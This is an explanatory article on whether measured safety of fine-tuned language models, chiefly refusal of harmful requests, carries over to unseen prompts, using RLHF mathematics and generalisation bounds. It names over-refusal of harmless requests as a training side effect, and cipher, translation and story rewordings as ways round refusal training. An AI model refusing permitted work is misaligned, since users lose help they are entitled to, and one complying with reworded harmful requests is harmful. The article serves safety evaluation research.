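# Do guarantees about a fine-tuned language model's answers carry over to prompts it has not seen?

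## What does a guarantee about a model's answers promise, and for which prompts?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The prompt may be a question, a long document followed by an instruction, or a whole conversation so far, and it usually includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Developers train these models to behave in certain ways, for example to decline requests for help with serious harm, and then publish test results as evidence that the training worked. The tests use particular prompts, but people who use the model will mostly type other ones. How far a result applies to those other prompts depends on exactly what the result shows.

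### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The output distribution for a prompt x, written π(y|x), gives this probability for every possible answer y. Sampling means picking each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

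Suppose that a model responds to a harmful request by opening with "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with probability 0.02, and that the opening determines whether it refuses or complies. Someone who asks once will probably see a refusal and conclude that the model refuses, but there is an 87% chance that it will comply at least once if asked a hundred times.

A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. *Greedy decoding*, the extreme case, always takes the most probable token, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as deterministic but prone to repetition. Changing the temperature changes π(y|x), so a guarantee has to specify the temperature it holds for. In tests of a small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt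 Sampling* (2026) found that harmful answers occurred at every temperature tried and became more frequent as the temperature rose.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's output distribution after it has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make those answers more probable. Other answers become less probable because the probabilities must sum to one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model samples its own answers. A second model, trained on human judgements of which answer is better, scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the usual way to limit this change, which is to penalise the model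 for moving away from a reference model, typically the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal. Both methods train on a finite list of prompts, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training also changes its answers to prompts that are not on the list.

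### Failure rates and two sources of chance

A guarantee forbids certain answers. The failure rate for a prompt, f(x), is the probability that a sampled answer is one of them:

f(x) = the sum of π(y|x) over all forbidden answers y

For the request above, f(x) is 0.02. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that it was small but not zero for many queries, including some that looked like failed attacks because the model nearly always refused them.

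Averaging over prompts requires saying which prompts, and how often each one turns up. A prompt distribution P is a source of prompts together with the probability of each. Its support is the set of prompts with positive probability. The average failure rate over P is then

F(P) = the sum of P(x) · f(x) over all prompts x

Nobody can write out the prompt distribution P for a real product. It is an idealisation long used in statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. Theorists often also assume that prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this assumption for its proofs but calls it unrealistic.

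Chance therefore enters a test twice, once when a prompt arrives and again when the model samples an answer to it. Miller separates the two. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the first term is 1/12 and the second, with one answer per question, is 1/6. Asking every question many times can therefore remove at most two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will shrink it. Tang and colleagues prove a similar limit for RLHF, where the part of the error that comes from having few prompts does not depend on K. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable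 Rewards*, make the same split, calling the error from prompts extrinsic and the error from answers intrinsic. They point out that a developer can sample more answers at will, while the number of training prompts stays fixed.

Which source of chance matters depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. If only those questions count, the only variation to measure is in the answers. But most tests use their questions to represent others that nobody has written yet, so the random choice of questions matters too.

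### Six promises and 3,000 clean answers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, using training prompts x₁ to xₙ from a source P. The developer holds back 3,000 further prompts from P, uses them neither for training nor for choosing the model, samples one answer to each, and finds no harmful answers. A guarantee about this model could promise at least six different things. In these promises, ε, t and δ are small numbers the developer picks, and Q is another source of prompts.

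1. On this one named prompt x₀, the model rarely fails: f(x₀) ≤ ε
2. On the training prompts, it rarely fails on average: (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n ≤ ε
3. On new prompts from the same source, it rarely fails on average: F(P) ≤ ε
4. On prompts from a different source, it rarely fails on average: F(Q) ≤ ε
5. On most prompts taken individually, it rarely fails: the probability that f(x) > t, for x drawn from P, is at most δ
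6. On every possible prompt, it rarely fails: f(x) ≤ ε for all x

The list runs roughly from the weakest promise to the strongest, but only the promise about every prompt implies all the others. The clean test provides different evidence about each one.

The test is a poor basis for even the narrowest promise because it took only one answer per prompt, and a prompt with a failure rate of 50% gives a clean answer half the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same prompt repeatedly. The flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

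A guarantee about one prompt needs either many answers to that prompt or a direct calculation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does the calculation. Its program builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a fixed checker decides whether each finished answer breaks the rule. The total probability of the answers found to break the rule so far is a proved lower limit on the failure rate f(x). Adding the probability of everything still unfinished gives a proved upper limit. This takes about two minutes per prompt for answers of at most 32 tokens. On 300 prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the program showed that Qwen3-4B's failure rate was above 10% on 54 and at or below 10% on 142, but left 104 undecided. The limits hold only at temperature 1 and only for what the checker counts as toxic.

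The developer can measure the average over the training prompts by running the model on them. The 3,000 answers can't be used for this, since none of them came from a training prompt. A good result on the training prompts is the least informative one to publish, because the model was trained on them.

The test was built to measure the average over new prompts from the same source. Each trial draws a prompt at random and samples one answer, which is harmful with probability F(P). One answer per prompt is enough because this probability already accounts for chance in both the prompt and the answer. If 3,000 trials produce no harmful answers, F(P) is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, though it may not be zero. This bound depends on the random draw, and it doesn't apply if the developer picked the prompts by hand or kept adjusting the model until these 3,000 produced no harmful answers.

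The test gives no guarantee for a different source Q without a further assumption relating Q to P. If Q contains prompts outside the support of P, the model could fail on every one of them without changing any of the 3,000 answers. Jones and colleagues use separate notation for the evaluation and deployment sources, but they have to assume the two are equal before they can forecast anything.

Published results show how much the source of the prompts matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often responses to harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, did not facilitate the harm. The figure was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which adds one. The weights were the same, but the added text cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of eleven. A developer who had measured only the second setting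 would have had no warning of the higher failure rate in the first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the opposite mismatch, because its test prompts are deliberately hard, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

Smaller changes can matter too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tuned a rule for when a model should answer or abstain, to keep errors under 10%. The rule still worked after a switch to formal phrasing, but it failed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Retuning it on examples of such prompts fixed the problem.

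The promise about most prompts individually sounds much stronger than one about an average, and the test supports a version of it. If F(P) is at most 0.1%, then at most 1% of prompts can have a failure rate above 10%, since otherwise those prompts alone would push the average over the limit. (This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability.) But the average doesn't show which prompts have such high failure rates, or whether any do. An attacker would much prefer a model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest to a model that fails once in a thousand tries on every prompt, yet both have an average failure rate of 0.1%.

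Evidence on real models leans towards failures being concentrated in some prompts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) sorted prompts by their risk of a harmful answer. For one of its models, the risk was close to zero for the safest half or so of prompts when the model answered once. For the worst 15–25%, the chance of at least one harmful answer rose to between 0.7 and 1.0 over 8 or 16 tries. A prompt needs a failure rate of only 14% per answer to reach 0.7 in eight tries. Wadhwa and colleagues measured the share of individually risky prompts directly, by running their calculation on 300 random draws from a distribution of requests for private email addresses wrapped in adversarial system prompts. For each of the five models they tested, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of that distribution had a failure rate above 10%.

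No number of clean answers can establish the promise about every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss a single bad one. The promise also cannot have ε = 0 for a model sampled from its full distribution at temperature 1, because the formula that produces the probabilities gives every token, and therefore every forbidden answer of ordinary length, a probability above zero. A promise of this kind needs a proof about the system, known as a certificate.

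### Why refusal is the usual test case

Most of the evidence on new prompts concerns refusal, partly because refusal is easier to grade than qualities that depend on taste, such as how good an essay is. Whether a model declined to explain how to make a poison is close to a yes-or-no question, so a grader can check thousands of answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

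A refusal rate is a slightly crude measure. Anthropic's graders found answers that refused the explicit request but gave closely related detail. In one case, the model would not give an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. The graders scored many such answers as failures. OpenAI's main measure is likewise whether a response stays within its safety policies, whatever form the response takes. Two refusal rates are therefore comparable only if the graders used the same criteria for a refusal. A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so Anthropic reports refusals of harmless requests as well.

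The second reason is that one harmful request can take many forms. A person can reword it, set it inside a story, put it into a cipher or translate it into Zulu. Each version is a new prompt x with its own output distribution, but the help requested is nearly the same, and so is the list of forbidden answers. If a model declines the request in plain English but complies with the cipher, the difference in f(x) comes from the form of the prompt, since the harm is unchanged.

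## What does the mathematics of fine-tuning say about prompts it never saw?

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline a harmful request in plain English but never trains it on the same request in cipher. For RLHF, an exact formula gives the answers that training should produce to the plain-English version. The formula does not constrain the tuned model's answers to the cipher version. This follows from the quantity that training tries to maximise.

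### The objective and its optimum

Let r(x, y) be the reward, which is the score that answer y earns on prompt x. The usual objective is

J = the average over training prompts x of [ R(x) − β · KL(x) ]

Here R(x) is the average reward of the model's answers to x, and KL(x) is the KL divergence of the tuned model's output distribution for x from the reference model's. The developer chooses the positive number β, which sets how heavily moving away from the reference model is penalized (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The penalty is needed because the reward usually comes from a second model that makes mistakes, and training on reward alone may exploit them (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that even a perfect reward would need the penalty, because without it the best strategy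 is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, which destroys the variety of the model's writing.

The bracket for one prompt does not involve the model's answers to any other prompt. If a model could set its answers to each prompt separately, training could therefore solve the prompts one at a time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this property to fix a single prompt throughout its proofs. For one prompt x, define

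π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's output distribution and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of π\*:

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the bracket cancels π_ref and leaves

β · log Z(x) − β · (the KL divergence of π from π\*)

Z(x) does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The only π that maximizes the bracket is therefore π\*.

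Korbak and colleagues derived this for whole texts, with no separate prompt. They read it as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence and π\* is the updated belief. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the version with prompts in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They credit the formula to earlier work and use it to train models directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Their derivation allows any reward function and any output distributions. It ends with the condition that the equality holds "for all x ∈ D", where D is the source of the training prompts.

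### Two prompts, one of them trained

Let A be the plain-English request and B the cipher version. The reference model answers each harmfully 20% of the time and refuses otherwise. The reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, and β is 0.25. The developer trains only on A.

The factor exp(r/β) is e⁴, or about 54.6, for a refusal and 1 for a harmful answer. On A, a refusal gets a weight of 0.8 × 54.6 = 43.7 and a harmful answer gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The harmful share falls from 20% to 0.2 / 43.9, or about 0.46%.

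The harmful share does not fall to zero, because removing the last of it would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward. A model that always refused A would score 0.9442 on the objective, slightly less than the optimum's 0.9454. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* proves that, for objectives of this kind, an optimal model never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model might give. A smaller β reduces the harmful share, to about 0.008% at β = 0.125.

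B has no weight in the average, so a model scores 0.9454 whether it always refuses B, still answers it harmfully 20% of the time, or always complies. Every output distribution on B is equally optimal.

The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the tuned model close to the reference model, applies only to training prompts, so it doesn't rule out the worst of these. If the model always complies with B, its KL divergence from the reference model on that prompt is log 5, or about 1.6. This is eight times the divergence on A, but the objective doesn't penalize it. A developer who watched the KL during training wouldn't notice, because the software estimates it from the model's answers to the training prompts.

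Extending the penalty to B would not help much, because even a model held exactly to the reference model on B would answer harmfully 20% of the time. A looser limit could permit a much higher rate, since a divergence of 1.6 is small for real training. For example, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with target KLs from 3 to 12 in one experiment.

A small average KL does little to limit how much the model's answers change on any one prompt, even a prompt inside the support. If B made up one training prompt in a thousand, raising its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 100% would add only 0.0016 to the average KL. The reward term would discourage that change, but it would be hard to detect from the average KL alone.

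The reference model and the reward model both accept any text, so anyone can work out π\* for B as well, and with the same rewards it again gives 0.46%. But nothing in the objective makes the tuned weights match π\* there. A developer could instead apply a formula of this kind whenever a prompt arrives. Korbak and colleagues describe methods that leave the weights alone and change how the software samples answers, for example by discarding unacceptable ones and drawing again. Such a system would cover B if the reward model scored answers to B correctly. However, the reward model also learned from a finite list of prompts, so its scores for B aren't guaranteed to be correct either.

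Rafailov and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some idea of how this freedom looks in practice. They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, one with their own method and one with PPO, which pursues the same objective. GPT-4 preferred the summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time for their method and 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%, so the gap between the methods grew from 4 points to 10. This is only suggestive, because PPO used extra Reddit prompts and either model may have fallen short of the optimum.

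### What an average implies about a single prompt

Markov's inequality works for any failure-rate threshold t, not just the 10% used earlier. The total probability of prompts with a failure rate above t is less than the mean failure rate divided by t. If the mean over a prompt distribution P is 0.1%, prompts that fail more than half the time have a total probability below 0.2%. With 10,000 equally weighted training prompts, that is fewer than 20 prompts.

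The same reasoning applies to a named prompt x. Its contribution to the mean is P(x) · f(x), so its failure rate f(x) is at most the mean divided by P(x). A prompt that makes up 1% of the distribution can fail at most 10% of the time. For one that makes up less than 0.1%, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless, and almost every prompt longer than a greeting is rarer than that. When P(x) is zero, as it is for B, there is no limit at all. (Whether an average over the training prompts also holds for their source is a separate matter, which generalization bounds address.)

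### Shared weights

A real model uses some of the same weights for prompts A and B, and these shared weights restrict how it can answer B. A very small linear model can show how.

In this example, each prompt x has two numerical features, φ(x). Training adjusts two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. This adds w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) to the log-odds of refusing x, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusal to that of harm. Prompt A has features (1, 0).

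At the optimum, the odds of refusing A are e⁴ times what they were before, so the log-odds have risen by 4 and w₁ must be 4. The other weight, w₂, multiplies a zero in A's features, so training leaves it at zero. The log-odds on B therefore change by four times B's first feature. If B's feature vector also has length 1, that first feature is the cosine of the angle between A's and B's vectors, which measures how closely they align.

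| B's features | Alignment with A | Change in log-odds of refusing B | Harmful share on B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +4 | 0.46% |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | +2 | 3.3% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | −2 | 65% |

The harmful share on A is 0.46% in every row. Training on A can make B much safer, leave it unchanged, or make it three times as dangerous, and we cannot tell which has happened by measuring A's answers.

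The table also assumes that w₂ started at zero. Setting w₂ to −10 would not change A's answers or the objective, but a model with B's features at (0.5, 0.87) would then comply with B more than 99% of the time. So even the favourable rows depend on where training began and how the algorithm updated the weights, because w₂ does not affect the objective.

An approximate version of the same calculation exists for language models, which have billions of weights. It goes back to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), which studied how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning. After one small training step, the change in the output distribution for any prompt is roughly a sum of contributions from the training prompts. Each contribution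 depends on the training prompt's reward and its similarity to the prompt in question. The similarity has two parts. The first compares the features the model computes just before it picks a token, as in the linear example, and the second reflects how training changes those features.

Tomihari measured the alignment of those features between different samples in two small models. The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with a minimum of 0.04. With the Qwen figures, the linear example gives a harmful share on B of about 1.8% at the average alignment and 17% at the lowest. These percentages are illustrations, not predictions, because the example leaves out changes to the features. They suggest that transfer is common but can nearly vanish for some pairs of prompts.

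High alignment also has a drawback. Tomihari proves that when no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, the part of the update that compares features always gives its largest boost to the rewarded token, whatever the prompt. If training rewards "Sorry" on A, that part makes "Sorry" more likely on harmless prompts too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's analysis to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. The same mechanism produces both over-refusal and the transfer to B that a developer wants. It depends on how similar the model's features are for two prompts, so it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones only as far as those features represent harm.

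*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested this linear picture on 14 language tasks and found that it often describes fine-tuning when the input includes a meaningful prompt, but fails on some tasks. The paper's theory also covers only early training. The similarities may change with longer training, although *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable.

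RLHF can be proved to transfer to new prompts under certain assumptions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a model much like the linear example, with features for each pair of prompt and answer. They assume that one fixed set of weights gives the correct reward on every prompt, so whatever the model learns about a feature on A is also right for B. They also assume "feature coverage", which means that the features of every possible prompt and answer lie almost entirely in directions covered by the training prompts, with a remainder that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In the linear example, this rules out a B with a large second feature.

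Given these assumptions, the tuned model's average score approaches the best possible one. Li and colleagues note that recovering the correct weights exactly is impossible without full coverage. Their experiments are simulations in which they chose the features, so the results confirm the theorem but don't show that any real model meets its conditions. A developer can't confirm coverage from the training prompts alone, because coverage is a claim about all the other prompts. Instead of coverage, Tang and colleagues assume that new prompts never fall outside the support of the data used to train the reward model, which excludes B.

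### No free lunch

Machine learning in general, not just language models, needs an assumption of this kind, as the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s established. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner finds out that six kinds taste bad and has to predict whether the other two do. There are four possible outcomes for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last.

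The same argument works for A and B. A learner that cannot read the cipher has only the training data, which consist of refusals to A. Those data would be identical whether B concealed a request for poison or one for a cake recipe, so the learner has to treat B the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all learning algorithms have the same expected error outside their training data if every possible problem is equally likely. Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, concludes that preferring one algorithm to another requires some assumption about which problems occur. He does not claim that all problems really are equally likely.

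Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all problems equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past examples then carry no information about new ones. They still accept the weaker claim that any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, which is enough here. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a quantitative result of this type. If the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task that some rule performs perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a one-in-ten chance of an error rate of 10% or more.

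Lattimore and Hutter (2011) are more optimistic. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, they argue that a general preference for simple explanations lets an algorithm succeed on all the problems anyone would care about. Wolpert replies to arguments of this type that their proponents have merely assumed a particular distribution of problems. A preference for simplicity would be a reasonable assumption for much of science, but it doesn't obviously help with B. "Decline requests that mention poison" is arguably a simpler rule than "decline requests for poison in any encoding", and both fit the training data perfectly.

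Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution is to treat an algorithm as having two inputs, the data and a model that encodes assumptions about the problem, and to state every guarantee relative to that model. In fine-tuning, many of those assumptions come from the reference model, which was trained on an enormous amount of text, possibly including text about ciphers. Whether its features place B near A depends on the particular reference model, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty on A can determine it.

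## What can training results promise about new prompts of the same kind?

If a tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of its 10,000 training prompts, we can't conclude that it will give harmful answers to about 2% of new prompts from the same source P, because the developer used those 10,000 prompts to choose the model. This is a problem even though a promise about prompts of the same kind looks safer than one about ciphers, which requires assumptions about the model's features.

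### Why a training score flatters the model

Suppose 1,000 models each fail on a random 10% of the prompts in P, independently of one another. A developer tests them all on the same 100 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures. A typical model fails about ten times, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 fails at most twice by luck. The developer would then report a failure rate of 2% or lower for a model that will fail on 10% of new prompts.

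Fine-tuning chooses among far more than 1,000 settings of the weights, and it searches for those that score well on the training prompts. At the extreme, a model could memorize the training prompts, refuse only exact matches, and comply with everything else. Its failure rate would be zero in training and close to 100% on new prompts of the same kind. Real tuned models are rarely this bad, but the training score alone can't rule this failure out.

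A generalization bound is a proved limit on the gap between a model's average score on sampled prompts and its average score over the distribution they came from. If the model was trained on those prompts, the bound has to allow for memorization as well as chance in which prompts were sampled.

### From one model to many

The simplest case is a single model that the developer fixed before drawing any prompts. Its failure rates on n independent prompts are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean F(P). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average is misleadingly low:

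the probability that F(P) exceeds the sample average by t or more ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(P) ≤ sample average + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The inequality holds for any model and any P, provided the prompts are drawn independently from P. It doesn't apply to a test set made of ten rewordings of each request, unless the developer counts each group of ten as one draw. It also doesn't apply to prompts that an attacker picked after studying the model.

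Now suppose there are M candidate models, all fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading average is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Allowing each candidate a chance of δ/M keeps the total at δ, and the margin becomes

√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This holds for all M candidates at once, so the developer can look at every result before picking one. Having more candidates to choose from widens the margin only a little. With the same 10,000 prompts, the margin is 2.2 points for a thousand candidates and 2.9 for a million.

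Fine-tuning every weight in a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights allows 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings, so ln M is about 44 billion. Getting the margin down to 10 points would then take 2.2 trillion prompts. With any realistic number of prompts, the formula gives a vacuous bound, one that is true but uninformative, such as "the failure rate is at most 100%".

### Shorter descriptions, smaller penalties

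The developer can divide δ unequally among the candidates, giving candidate h any share w(h), provided that the shares add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the sampled prompts. These shares form the prior. In the margin, ln(1/w(h)) replaces ln M, so the penalty depends only on the chosen model's share.

The shares can be set by length of description. Suppose a code gives each candidate its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another, and a candidate with a string of L bits gets the share 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most 1. Each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator. If a candidate compresses to C bits, marking where the string ends adds roughly another 2 ln C to the numerator.

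This works because few models have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit thousands of training prompts by luck. A model that had only memorized its training prompts would usually need a long description, because the description would have to contain the prompts in some form.

The description only has to cover the change that tuning made, because the base model is the same for every candidate and adds no bits, however large it is. The proof requires the base model to be independent of the sampled prompts, as Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) state in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. If the base model's original training text included those prompts, the prior depends on the data and the proof fails.

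This is the compression version of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In the general version, the developer may choose a distribution over models instead of one model, and the penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. The KL penalty in RLHF is different because it compares two distributions over answers. Keeping a model's answers close to the reference model's does not by itself make the model's description short.

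### Sampled answers and fixed noise

Zhu and colleagues used this approach to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter language models tuned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests, so there are no errors from a reward model.

The proof first has to account for the randomness of the answers. The union bound compares all the candidate models on one sample, which must come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. This holds for the prompts but not for the answers, because each model has its own output distribution.

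Their solution is the Gumbel-max trick. Before the model runs, the software draws a random number from a fixed Gumbel distribution for every vocabulary token at every position in the answer. At each position, it adds these numbers to the model's log-probabilities (at temperature 1) and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

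For example, the model that opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with probability 0.02 has log-probabilities that differ by 3.89. "Sure" is therefore chosen only when its noise is at least 3.89 higher than the noise for "Sorry", which happens 2% of the time. All the randomness is now in the noise, which has the same distribution for every model. A prompt together with its noise acts like one longer test question, to which each candidate model gives a single fixed answer.

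Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound now apply twice, once to the prompts and once to the noise. For scores between 0 and 1, n training prompts, K answers to each and a tuned model of C bits, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all candidates at once,

true average score ≥ measured average − (1 + 1/√K) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

In the first bracket, the 1 comes from the prompts and the 1/√K from the answers.

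### An update smaller than a kilobyte

The theorem depends only on the tuned model's final size and score, so the developer can find that model by any method. Zhu and colleagues used this freedom to train a large update and then compress it.

They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller add-on. Then they trained a student with a far smaller add-on of 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, which gives much more information than one right-or-wrong mark per answer. They then rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

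For mathematics, it takes 7,642 bits to record which of the five values each number has, 80 bits to list the values, and 4 bits to record which of ten rounding schemes was used. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The programming student took only 3,426 bits because more than 80% of its numbers rounded to the same value near zero.

Zhu and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts, rather than to all 456,285 mathematics prompts, which would have meant generating 29 million answers. Using this sample adds a separate penalty of √(ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096)), or 2.2 points at δ = 0.05, and changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ) in the main penalty.

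The main penalty for mathematics works out as follows. The 7,726 bits contribute 5,355 to the numerator, and the other two terms bring it to 5,377. Dividing by twice the number of prompts gives 0.00589, whose square root is 0.0768. Multiplying by 1.125, for 64 answers per prompt, gives 8.6 points. The same calculation for all four domains gives:

| Domain | Training prompts | Bits | Main penalty (points) | Penalty for scoring 4,096 prompts (points) | Total (points) |
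|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The totals, which use unrounded figures, match the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the bounds and the students' measured accuracy. The bounds are 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they prove that the training improved the average score on new prompts from the same source. A bound below the base model's accuracy would not have proved this, even if it were above zero.

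Text-to-SQL (turning a written question into a database query) has the longest description but the smallest penalty, because it has 5.6 times as many prompts as mathematics. With only as many prompts as mathematics, its main penalty would have been 8.8 points. The length of the description matters just as much. If the mathematics model had been fixed before anyone drew the prompts, its main penalty would have been 0.2 points instead of 8.6. Nearly all of that penalty comes from choosing the model with the same data.

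The guarantee covers the compressed students, which kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, but not the teachers themselves. When Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary LoRA directly to the 4-billion-parameter model, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding they tried. They also point out that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works on the much larger models that companies deploy. Size may not be the main obstacle, though. In Lamb and colleagues' tests of models that judge whether answers are safe, the complexity of the update affected the bounds more than the size of the base model did.

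The guarantee requires a prior that is independent of the sample, and this one may not be. The mathematics questions come from NuminaMath, a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5-4B was released in 2026, so the base model's training text may have contained them. Each training run lasted 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 of the mathematics questions. Most of the rest could have served as held-out prompts, which would have given a tighter guarantee without any compression. The compression bound is more useful when labelled data are too scarce to set aside, or when the aim is to explain why a tuned model generalizes.

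### More answers or more prompts?

For RLHF, the learned reward and the KL penalty add extra terms to the bound. Tang and colleagues derive one for a model's score on the full objective. They assume that the software estimates the KL from sampled answers and clips each estimate to lie between −τ and τ, which keeps rare extreme values from dominating. For a model fixed in advance, the part of the error due to sampling is at most

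(1 + 2βτ) · [ √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2nK ) ]

Only the second root contains K, the number of answers per prompt. Without the factor in front, 1,000 prompts with 64 answers each give a limit of 5.3 points at δ = 0.05. Infinitely many answers per prompt would lower it only to 4.7, while the same 64,000 answers spread over 64,000 different prompts would lower it to 1.2.

If only writing answers took compute, one answer per prompt would therefore be best. In practice, the model also has to process each new prompt before it can answer, and further answers to the same prompt can reuse that work. Tang and colleagues calculate that the best number of answers per prompt is then the ratio of the compute for processing a prompt to the compute for writing an answer, raised to the power 2/3. If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing an answer, the best number is four.

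With β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the factor in front equals 3, so the limit on the full objective is three times as wide as a limit on the reward alone.

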